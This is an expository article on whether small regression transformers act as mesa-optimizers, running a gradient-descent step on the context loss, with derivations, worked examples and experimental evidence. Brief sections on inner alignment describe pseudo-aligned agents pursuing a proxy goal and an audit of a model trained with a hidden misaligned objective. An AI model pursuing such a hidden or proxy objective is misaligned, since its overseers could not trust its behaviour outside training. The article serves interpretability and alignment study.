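# Regression transformers as mesa-optimizers with a known inner objective

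## What are these networks, and what does "mesa-optimizer" mean?

A regression transformer is a small neural network that takes worked examples from a regression problem as input and predicts the label of one further case. It has the same transformer architecture as a language model, but its input is vectors of numbers instead of text. Researchers build these networks to study in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to improve its predictions while its weights stay fixed. Some of these networks appear to run a short learning procedure each time they process an input, and in the simplest cases researchers can write that procedure as a formula. AI safety researchers call a trained model that itself runs an optimization process a "mesa-optimizer". Regression transformers are among the few candidates for which researchers can state both the process and the quantity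 it reduces.

In-context learning first drew attention in large language models. If a user types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually give the French for the fourth. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learned from the three pairs exists only in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the input. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell how much the model learns from the examples, because its training data probably included all four French words and the examples may only show it which task to perform. A cleaner experiment needs a task whose answer cannot have been in the training data.

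### The regression task

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, credit Garg and colleagues (2022) with starting the study of in-context learning on chosen families of functions. For linear functions the recipe is short. The experimenter draws a hidden coefficient vector $w^*$ with $d$ entries from a normal distribution, draws inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and one more input $x_q$, and computes the labels $y_i = w^{*\top}x_i$. The network receives

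$$(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_q)$$

and has to predict $w^{*\top}x_q$. The pairs are the context, and $x_q$ is the query. For the next prompt the experimenter throws $w^*$ away and draws a new one. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained their networks this way for 500,000 iterations, with 40 pairs in each prompt. They scored a prediction at every position in the sequence, where Zhang and colleagues score only the final query.

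The task is useful because $w^*$ is drawn afresh for each prompt, so no setting of the weights can store the right coefficients. If the entries of $w^*$ and of the inputs are independent standard normal variables, a network that ignored the context could do no better than predict zero every time, with a mean squared error of $d$. But $d$ noiseless pairs almost always determine $w^*$ exactly, so a network that used them well could reduce the error to zero. With fewer than $d$ pairs, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the context perfectly, and different learning rules give different predictions for the same query. Akyürek and colleagues used problems of this kind to distinguish between the rules a network might be following.

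### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Linear regression has textbook solutions, and researchers compare the networks against them. All of them start from the squared error of a candidate vector $w$ on the context:

$$L_{\text{in}}(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top x_i - y_i\right)^2 .$$

Ordinary least squares picks the $w$ that makes this as small as possible. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, and the answer is

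$$w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

whenever the inverse exists. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the size of the coefficients, which changes the solution to

$$w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. That helps when the labels are noisy or the pairs are few.

Gradient descent gets to a solution by small corrections. It starts from some guess $w_0$, works out the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

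$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{in}}(w_0) = w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each pair contributes its input vector, scaled by how wrong the current guess is on that pair.

A one-dimensional case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the context is the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2, and the query is 3. Least squares finds the slope 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ finds a slope of 10/6 and predicts 5. One gradient step from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ reaches a slope of 1 and predicts 3. A second step reaches a slope of 1.5, a third reaches 1.75, and further steps approach 2. All three methods use the same squared error, but an observer could easily tell a network that takes one step from one that solves the problem outright.

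More data does not always make a single gradient step accurate. Zhang and colleagues consider inputs with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which vary more in some directions than in others. One step from zero on the average loss then lands near $\Lambda w^*$, however many pairs there are, which is far from $w^*$ unless $\Lambda$ is close to the identity. A preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, can correct this. The ideal one here is $\Lambda^{-1}$, which makes the step move further along directions in which the inputs vary little.

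### What an attention layer computes

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In the format Zhang and colleagues use, each context pair forms one token $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query forms the token $(x_q, 0)$, with a zero where the label should go. The network's prediction replaces that zero in the output.

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies every token $e_i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The "query" in "query vector" is attention jargon and has nothing to do with the regression query; every token has one.) To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_j$ with each key, turns these scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the token:

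$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i , \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j)} ,$$

where $P$ is one more learned matrix. The function that turns scores into weights is the softmax. Standard transformers run several such "heads" side by side and follow them with a small feed-forward network and a normalization step.

Much of the theory concerns linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, usually divided by the number of pairs $N$, so $a_{ij} = k_i^\top q_j / N$. Zhang and colleagues chose this version because it is easier to analyse and can still learn linear models in context.

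Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the layer outputs an average of the values, and the exponential lets one well-matched token dominate that average. Scores of 0, 1 and 5 become weights of about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. A softmax layer can therefore look up one particular token and copy it almost exactly. Without the softmax, linear attention keeps the weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 5 and has no built-in way to sharpen the contrast or hold the total fixed as the context grows. Its output is always a cubic polynomial in the token entries, because the value, key and query vectors each contribute one factor.

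Linear attention computes a sum whose weights can take either sign and any size. The gradient above is a sum of that form, which is why a linear layer can carry out a gradient step. Networks with linear attention are simplified versions of those inside commercial language models, so results about them need separate evidence before anyone extends them to commercial models.

### Two losses, two sets of weights

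Two squared errors are now in play, and much confusion about these networks comes from mixing them up. Write $\theta$ for all the learned matrices in the network and $f_\theta$ for its prediction. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_N,y_N,x_q) - w^{*\top}x_q\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over fresh draws of the hidden vector, the context and the query. This is the outer objective. The experimenter chose it, it measures error on the query, and reducing it changes $\theta$. Once training ends, $\theta$ never moves again.

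The supposed inner objective is $L_{\text{in}}$, the error on the pairs in a single context. Reducing it leaves $\theta$ unchanged and changes only the network's implicit weights, a vector of regression coefficients that describes how the network responds to queries under that context. These weights aren't stored in the network's file, because the network computes them anew for each prompt. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, describe them as a kind of fast weights in the transformer's short-term memory. Akyürek and colleagues estimate them by holding the context fixed, feeding in many different queries, and fitting a linear function to the network's answers.

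Gradient descent can occur at both levels. The training algorithm runs it on $\theta$ over hundreds of thousands of prompts. The claim about regression transformers is that the trained network also runs it, on the implicit weights, in a single pass over one prompt.

Lowering one of the two losses usually lowers the other, since coefficients that fit the context tend to predict the query. But if the labels are noisy and there are only as many pairs as dimensions, least squares reaches zero context error by fitting the noise, and its query prediction can be far off. Ridge regression accepts some error on the context and predicts the query better. The best procedure by the outer objective therefore isn't necessarily the one that minimizes the raw context loss, and we can't tell what a network minimizes internally just from its good performance on queries.

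Akyürek and colleagues connect this arrangement to older work on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, which also has an inner and an outer level. In that work, researchers program the inner learning procedure and use training to tune parts of it, such as its starting point or step size. A transformer trained on regression prompts has no such procedure in its code, so any it has must come from training.

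### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the vocabulary for this situation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, was optimized by a human designer to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

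Training a neural network is a search of this kind, through possible settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the model it finds is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as a counterpart to *meta*), and the criterion it uses to choose its outputs is the mesa-objective. They stress that the term refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is an optimization algorithm, and not to a separate agent inside it. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the goal an observer would infer from the system's behavior, since even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense.

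For regression transformers, the base objective is the outer objective $L_{\text{out}}$, and the proposed mesa-objective is the inner objective $L_{\text{in}}$. Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" along these lines, to emphasize that the network learns the mechanism through training rather than having it built in. This is a looser requirement than an internal search over alternatives, and it is disputed whether a fixed gradient step meets the stricter definition. Von Oswald and colleagues also concede that training on regression prompts more or less forces a network to learn in context. The experimenter does not specify which learning procedure the network will use.

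### Why a known inner objective is worth having

Safety researchers care about mesa-objectives because nobody specifies them. The base optimizer selects a model for its outputs on the training data, so it can select a model with any internal objective that produces good outputs there. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. They call such a system pseudo-aligned, and the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem.

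Watching the agent during training would not expose the fault. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, so an agent that maximizes button presses acts exactly like one that maximizes light. They therefore wanted interpretability methods that could determine from a network's internals whether it is optimizing and for what. In 2019 they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than existing ones, and they thought a candidate would be hard to verify because researchers could tell little about what happens inside a network and the word "optimizer" was imprecise.

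A small network that turned out to run gradient descent would therefore be a valuable discovery. The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* calls the idea "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild", then explains why two papers on the subject were disappointing. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, offers a different kind of candidate, a network trained by reinforcement learning. It describes the network as a concrete mesa-optimizer and identifies its plans, its model of how actions change the world, and "sort of a value function". The words "sort of" show why regression is appealing. Its proposed objective is one line of algebra, and an experimenter can compute its value for any context.

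Methods for objective recovery, which infer what a network optimizes from its behaviour, weights or activations, need to be tested on networks whose objective is already known. One way to get such a network is to train the objective into it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden misaligned objective, then asked teams who did not know about the objective to investigate the model. Nobody deliberately trains an inner objective into a regression transformer, so identifying the inner objective requires a mathematical argument that the network's computation equals a gradient step on the context loss, and evidence that training produces that computation.

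## How can an attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent?

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave weights for a single linear attention layer that make it change its tokens exactly as one gradient step on the context loss would. Their argument appears in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which came out before *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, and is short enough to check by hand.

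### Changing the labels instead of the coefficients

Take the context loss $L_{\text{in}}$ and divide it by the number of pairs, so that $L(w) = L_{\text{in}}(w)/N$. This only rescales the step size. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ from starting coefficients $w_0$ then changes them by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i .$$

An attention layer has nowhere obvious to put this change, since all it can do is add something to each token. Von Oswald and colleagues get round the problem by looking at what the step does to the error on each pair:

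$$(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w_0^\top x_i - y_i',\qquad\text{where}\quad y_i' = y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i .$$

The updated coefficients have the same error on the old label $y_i$ as the old coefficients have on the new label $y_i'$. The loss depends only on these errors, so updating the coefficients has the same effect on it as keeping them and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label. A layer can subtract this term because the labels are entries in the tokens.

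For token $j$, the layer has to add the following amount to the label entry:

$$-\Delta w^\top x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)\left(x_i^\top x_j\right).$$

This already has the form of linear attention. Each context pair contributes its current error, multiplied by the dot product of its input and token $j$'s input.

### The four matrices

With tokens $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, von Oswald and colleagues choose

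$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and set the label to zero, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix does the reverse: it clears the input and puts the error $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$ in the label entry. The projection matrix $P$ supplies the learning rate and the average. With these matrices the layer leaves every input as it was and adds to each label entry the amount derived above:

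$$(x_j,\ y_j)\;\to\;(x_j,\ y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j).$$

This is their Proposition 1. A single head changes every token at once, including the query.

Other matrices would implement the same step, because the layer's output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Anyone checking a trained layer against the construction therefore has to compare these products and correct for their scale. The layer can also take a preconditioned gradient step. If a symmetric matrix $A$ replaces the identity block in $W_K^\top W_Q$, the score becomes $x_i^\top A x_j$ and the layer steps along $A$ times the gradient.

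The query's prediction should change from $w_0^\top x_q$ to $w_0^\top x_q + \Delta w^\top x_q$, but the layer subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_q$ from whatever the label entry contains. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore store the negative of the prediction. The entry starts at $-w_0^\top x_q$, the layer changes it to $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_q$, and multiplying by $-1$ at the end recovers the prediction. Transformers usually finish with a projection matrix that can absorb this factor. A one-layer network could avoid the flip by reversing the sign of $P$, but the context labels would then move the wrong way, and a second layer would start from the wrong errors.

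Setting $w_0 = 0$ simplifies the construction. The query token becomes $(x_q, 0)$, the format experimenters already use, and the value matrix only has to negate the label. The proof sums over the context pairs and leaves out the query. If the sum included the query token, the token would contribute a value of $w_0^\top x_q + w_0^\top x_q = 2w_0^\top x_q$, as though it were a labelled example with that error. With $w_0 = 0$ this contribution is zero in the first layer, so the query does not need to be left out there.

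### A worked example

Suppose the context has two pairs, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = -1$. The query is $(1,1)$ and the learning rate is 1. The coefficients $(2,-1)$ fit both pairs exactly, so the answer for the query is $2 - 1 = 1$.

Gradient descent starts from $w_0 = (0,0)$, where the errors are $-2$ and $1$. The gradient is

$$\tfrac12\left[-2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1)\right] = (-1,\ 0.5),$$

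and one step in the opposite direction gives the coefficients $(1,-0.5)$. The prediction for the query is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

The attention layer receives the tokens $(1,0,2)$, $(0,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The query's dot product with each context input is 1, and the two values are $-2$ and $1$. Their weighted sum is $-1$, which $P$ halves to $-0.5$. Flipping the sign gives 0.5, which is half of $2\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 1$.

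The layer also changes the context tokens in the same pass. The label 2 becomes 1 and the label $-1$ becomes $-0.5$, because each new label is the old one minus the prediction made with coefficients $(1,-0.5)$. Zero coefficients therefore have the same loss on the new labels, 0.3125, as $(1,-0.5)$ has on the old ones. The loss of zero coefficients on the old labels is 1.25.

One layer starting from zero can also be described as a kernel smoother, a kind of estimator statisticians have used since the 1960s. Its prediction is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each input is to the query, and this description requires no gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues accept the equivalence but argue that it comes from looking at a single layer. With several layers, the labels in the sum change from one layer to the next.

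### Repeating the step

A second layer with the same matrices receives labels 1 and $-0.5$ in the context and $-0.5$ in the query's entry. It adds $\tfrac12(-1+0.5) = -0.25$ to that entry, so the prediction rises to 0.75. This equals a second gradient step because zero coefficients have the same error on the reduced labels as the updated coefficients have on the original labels.

| Layers applied | Context labels | Query's label entry | Implicit weights | Prediction |
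|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5 | −0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.25 | −0.75 | (1.5, −0.75) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25, −0.125 | −0.875 | (1.75, −0.875) | 0.875 |

The general rule appears in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers* (2024). After $\ell$ layers the query's label entry is $-w_\ell^\top x_q$, where $w_0 = 0$ and

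$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell\,\nabla L(w_\ell).$$

Each layer can have its own preconditioner $A_\ell$, so the gradient step can differ from layer to layer in a deep network. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that linear attention can implement various algorithms for linear regression.

Leaving the query out of the sum matters more when layers are stacked, because starting from zero coefficients prevents an error only at the first layer. At the second layer the query's label entry is $-0.5$, so including it would add 0.5 (its value of 0.5, times its dot product of 2 with itself, times one half). The entry would end at $-0.25$ instead of $-0.75$, and the prediction would fall to 0.25. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026), whose experiments include networks 30 layers deep, uses an attention mask that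 lets every token attend to the labelled examples but not to the query.

### Correcting for uneven curvature

In the worked example, a learning rate of 2 would have reached the exact answer in one step, because the two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. In most contexts the inputs are less evenly spread, so the loss curves more in some directions than in others. The curvatures of the summed loss are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $X$ now has the inputs as its columns (in the earlier least-squares formula they were rows, so the same matrix was $X^\top X$). A gradient step on this loss multiplies the remaining error in the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$.

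Gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.25, the best rate is 1.6. A step at that rate overshoots in the steep direction and undershoots in the shallow one, leaving 60% of the error in each. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is the condition number, here 4, and the higher it is, the more steps gradient descent needs.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and they proposed a variant, GD++, to describe what those networks compute. In GD++ each layer takes the gradient step and also replaces every input $x$, including the query's, by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x$, where $\gamma$ is a number fixed by the weights. This needs no extra head. The key and query matrices stay as before, and the other two become

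$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0\\ 0 & \eta/N\end{pmatrix}.$$

The values now contain the inputs as well as the errors, so the layer adds $-\gamma\sum_i x_i(x_i^\top x_j) = -\gamma XX^\top x_j$ to the input part of token $j$.

The next layer then works with inputs $X' = (I-\gamma XX^\top)X$. The matrix $I - \gamma XX^\top$ has the same eigenvectors as $XX^\top$, with eigenvalues $1-\gamma\lambda$. It enters $X'X'^\top$ once on each side, so each eigenvalue changes as

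$$\lambda \;\to\; \lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the eigenvalue 1 becomes 0.25 and the eigenvalue 0.25 becomes about 0.19. The condition number falls from 4 to about 1.3. With the best learning rate for the new inputs, a gradient step leaves about 13% of the error instead of 60%.

The labels are still a linear function of the transformed inputs, and the query has gone through the same transformation, so the task is still linear regression. However, if an eigenvalue equals $1/\gamma$, it becomes zero and the corresponding direction is lost from the data. Von Oswald and colleagues measured $\gamma$ in trained two-layer networks that apply the same layer twice, and found that it fell from 0.179 for contexts of 10 pairs to 0.029 for contexts of 100. Longer contexts have larger eigenvalues, and in each case the eigenvalues stayed below $1/\gamma$.

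They explain the speed-up only heuristically, by comparing the transformation to the first terms of a series for the inverse of $XX^\top$. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that, with suitable settings, GD++ reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ in $O(\log\kappa + \log\log 1/\epsilon)$ layers, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. Plain gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log 1/\epsilon$ steps. GD++'s faster rate puts it among the second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

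### The older idea of fast weights

The construction builds on an earlier result about linear attention. Without the softmax, the layer's sum can be regrouped:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q_j .$$

The bracket is a matrix that depends on the context but not on the token being updated. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this makes linear attention equivalent, apart from normalization, to systems Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. In those systems, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights generates the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace this regrouping to 1964 work on kernel machines.

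In the worked example, the label row of the bracketed matrix is $-2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (-2,1)$. Half of that is $(-1, 0.5)$, the gradient at zero. An observer can therefore calculate the gradient from a layer's keys and values, even if the code that runs the layer never forms the matrix.

Schlag and colleagues were interested in memory, and the plain sum is a poor memory because it can only add. If the key $(1,0)$ arrives twice with the value 2, looking it up returns 4. They replaced the sum with the delta rule, an error-correcting update from 1960:

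$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top ,$$

where the network computes $\beta$ from the current token. The rule writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one, so a repeated pair has no effect once the memory returns the right value. It is also a gradient step on the squared error of a single pair. Schlag and colleagues thus obtained an inner gradient rule by redesigning the layer, whereas von Oswald and colleagues kept the standard linear layer and put the input and label in the same token. Their layer only adds, and the correction comes at the next layer, through the reduced labels.

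Irie and Gershman list the loss that each update rule reduces. The delta rule reduces the squared error $\frac12\|v - Wk\|^2$, and the plain additive rule reduces $-v^\top W k$. The two losses have the same gradient at $W = 0$, so a single gradient step from zero on one loss is also a gradient step on the other.

### Heavier constructions

In parallel work, Akyürek and colleagues proved a related result for ordinary transformers, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and normalization. Each of their tokens holds either an input or a label, so the network must first combine each input with its label. This step is unnecessary in Proposition 1, where each token already holds both.

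*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning? Investigations with Linear Models* builds learning algorithms from four operations, each of which fits in one transformer layer: copying entries to a later token, multiplying matrices stored in a token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a linear map. A gradient step on one example is a chain of these operations. The network copies $x$ to the position of its label, computes $w^\top x$, subtracts $y$, multiplies the result by $x$, adds the term from the ridge penalty, and updates $w$. It then copies the updated $w$ to the next input and takes their dot product to make the prediction.

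The chain handles one example at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each and a token size proportional to $d$, so a full pass over $n$ examples needs a number of layers proportional to $n$. The layer of von Oswald and colleagues handles the whole context at once. The chain's advantage is that the coefficients appear explicitly among the network's activations.

Multiplying two stored numbers takes some ingenuity, because a feed-forward network only adds its inputs and bends the result. Akyürek and colleagues use the curvature of the GeLU, a smooth activation function common in transformers:

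$$ab \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\left[\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\right].$$

The approximation is good for small numbers. With $a = b = 0.1$ it gives about 0.0099, against a true product of 0.01.

Their second construction avoids gradient descent and works towards the closed-form ridge solution. The difficulty is the matrix inverse, which they handle with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Write $B$ for the current inverse, which starts at $I/\lambda$. A new example $x$ adds the term $xx^\top$ to the matrix, and the new inverse is

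$$B - \frac{(Bx)(Bx)^\top}{1 + x^\top Bx}.$$

The network can therefore update the inverse one example at a time, using layer normalization for the division. Storing the inverse requires tokens of size proportional to $d^2$. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses the same division trick to fit a straight line with an intercept in only two layers of masked linear attention. The first layer subtracts the averages of the inputs and labels, and the second divides their covariance by the variance of the inputs.

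### What a construction proves

All these results concern what some choice of weights can compute, not whether training finds those weights. Akyürek and colleagues describe their bounds as sufficient to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it, and Hagiwara considers it still unclear whether training has produced the implementations in the literature. Proposition 1 has the same limitation, since reversing the sign of $P$ gives an equally exact construction that takes a gradient ascent step on the context loss.

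A matching prediction is also weak evidence. In the worked example, ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives the coefficients $(1,-0.5)$ and predicts 0.5, as does one gradient step. If the first pair is instead $x_1 = (2,0)$ with label 4, the gradient step predicts 3.5 and ridge regression predicts 1.1. An experimenter therefore has to compare the algorithms across many contexts and should preferably check the weights too. Proposition 1 makes checking the weights practical because it specifies two small matrix products to compare with those of a trained layer.

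## Do small trained networks learn that algorithm?

A trained layer could solve regression problems with matrices quite unlike those of Proposition 1. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers from small random weights and compared first their outputs and then their weights with those of the construction. For one layer, the match is nearly exact, and later theorems explain why. Networks with more layers do better than plain gradient descent, and it is harder to establish what they do instead.

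### One layer against one gradient step

Each prompt contained 10 pairs in 10 dimensions. The researchers drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, drew the hidden coefficients (the "teacher") from a standard normal distribution, and added no noise to the labels. Every update used 2,048 new prompts, and they repeated the training with five random seeds. For contexts of 100 pairs, they report eigenvalues of at most 17.2, but inputs between −1 and 1 should give an average of about 33. The reported figures fit inputs between −½ and ½. Both methods ran on the same data, so the comparison is valid with either range.

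Von Oswald and colleagues compared the network with a single gradient step from zero coefficients. They tuned only the step's learning rate, choosing the value that gave the lowest query error on 10,000 tasks. Because they chose it to solve regression problems, not to imitate the network, the procedure does not force the two to match.

On another 10,000 tasks, the researchers measured the distance between the two predictions. They also compared the predictions' sensitivities, which are their derivatives with respect to the query input. A one-layer network's prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivity is the whole vector of implicit weights. The researchers measured the distance between the two sensitivity vectors and their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. After training, the cosine similarity was almost exactly 1 and the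 distances were small.

This result rules out least squares, which would recover the teacher exactly from ten noiseless pairs. With these inputs, the cosine similarity between the teacher and the gradient step is typically only about 0.7. A network could still compute the same outputs as a gradient step by other means.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compared the weights themselves, using the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$. To correct for scale, they divided the first product by the average of its diagonal and multiplied the second by the same number. They then averaged both with their counterparts in the construction. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained layer and the construction. If the trained layer had made its predictions with a different arrangement of matrices, the average would probably have had a higher loss than either. For one layer, the test is almost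 unnecessary because plots of the rescaled products look just like the construction.

Part of that resemblance does not depend on learning. According to the formula Zhang and colleagues derive, a one-layer network's prediction depends only on the last row of $PW_V$ and the first $d$ columns of $W_K^\top W_Q$. The remaining entries don't affect the prediction, so if they are near zero after training, that may only reflect the small starting weights.

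#### Rescaled problems and repeated steps

A learned rule that matches gradient descent on the training distribution might differ from it on other data. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore drew test inputs from $[-\alpha,\alpha]$ instead of $[-1,1]$, and in a separate test multiplied the teacher by $\alpha$. The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss in both tests.

The trained network and the gradient step both failed on wider inputs. The gradient step fails because a learning rate tuned for one range overshoots on a larger one. By direct calculation, doubling the range raises its squared error from about half the error of always predicting zero to about five times that error. Least squares would still have been exact. The matching failures are better evidence that the network learned gradient descent than the matching successes are, because a network that had learned a more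 capable method would not have failed in this way.

Scaling the teacher also tests whether the trained layer's prediction is proportional to the labels, as a gradient step from zero is. In general, a linear attention layer's prediction can also include a term that doesn't depend on the labels and another that grows with their squares. Doubling the teacher doubles the gradient step's prediction, but it leaves the first of these terms unchanged and quadruples the second. The losses still matched under scaling, so any such terms must be very small.

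Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. At first both the layer and gradient descent diverged. Repeated steps enlarge the error in any direction where the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, and the best learning rate for a single step is high enough to cause this in some contexts. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and equally for 50 steps. With other multipliers, gradient descent was slightly more robust.

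Applying the layer repeatedly tests weights that training did not constrain, because the training loss depended only on the query's label entry, which started at zero. The second application also depends on how the first changed the context tokens, so the layer has to subtract the right amounts from the context labels and leave the inputs nearly unchanged.

When training reused one fixed batch of tasks instead of drawing fresh ones, layers trained on 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on more than 2,048 aligned almost perfectly. With some random seeds, the loss barely improved for a long time, then dropped suddenly to the gradient-descent loss. Adding a second attention head removed these plateaus.

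### Why a single layer ends up with one step

The best step size follows from a short calculation. Write $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the second-moment matrix of the context inputs. With noiseless labels, one step from zero gives the coefficients $\eta S w^*$. If the inputs and the teacher are standard normal, the expected squared error on the query is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(I-\eta S)\,w^*\|^2 = d\left(1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\,\frac{N+d+1}{N}\right),$$

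which is smallest at

$$\eta^* = \frac{N}{N+d+1}.$$

For $N=d=10$, the best step size is 10/21, or about 0.48. A step of 1 would be right on average, since $S$ averages to the identity, but $S$ varies so much between contexts of ten pairs that a full step gives 10% more error than always predicting zero. A single layer of this kind is a poor regression solver, since even the best step leaves 11/21, or about 52%, of the error from always predicting zero.

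The value 10/21 assumes normal inputs with variance 1, but the experiments use uniform inputs. Uniform variables have no long tails, so $S$ fluctuates less, and the same calculation gives a best rate of $N/(N+d-0.2)$ divided by the variance. For inputs between −1 and 1, which have variance 1/3, this is about 1.52.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives a short proof that replacing the number $\eta$ with an arbitrary $d\times d$ matrix would not help, because the unique best matrix is $\frac{N}{N+d+1}I$. The proof assumes that the layer already has the form of a preconditioned gradient step. It recovers a special case of a theorem by Ahn and colleagues in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Their theorem covers normal inputs with unequal variances and shows that the global minimum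 of the training loss is also a single preconditioned gradient step, with a preconditioner that depends on the distribution of the inputs.

#### Does training reach the minimum?

These results locate the minimum of the outer objective, but the loss is not convex in the weights, so a training run could stop somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues proved that it doesn't, under four assumptions:

- The inputs are normal with covariance $\Lambda$, the teacher is standard normal, and the labels have no noise.
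- Training minimizes the exact expected loss, as if over infinitely many prompts.
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The weights start small and in a particular pattern. $PW_V$ has a single non-zero entry, which acts on the label, and $W_K^\top W_Q$ acts only on the inputs.

Training then converges to a global minimum, where the network's prediction is

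$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\right),\qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac1N\left(\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\right).$$

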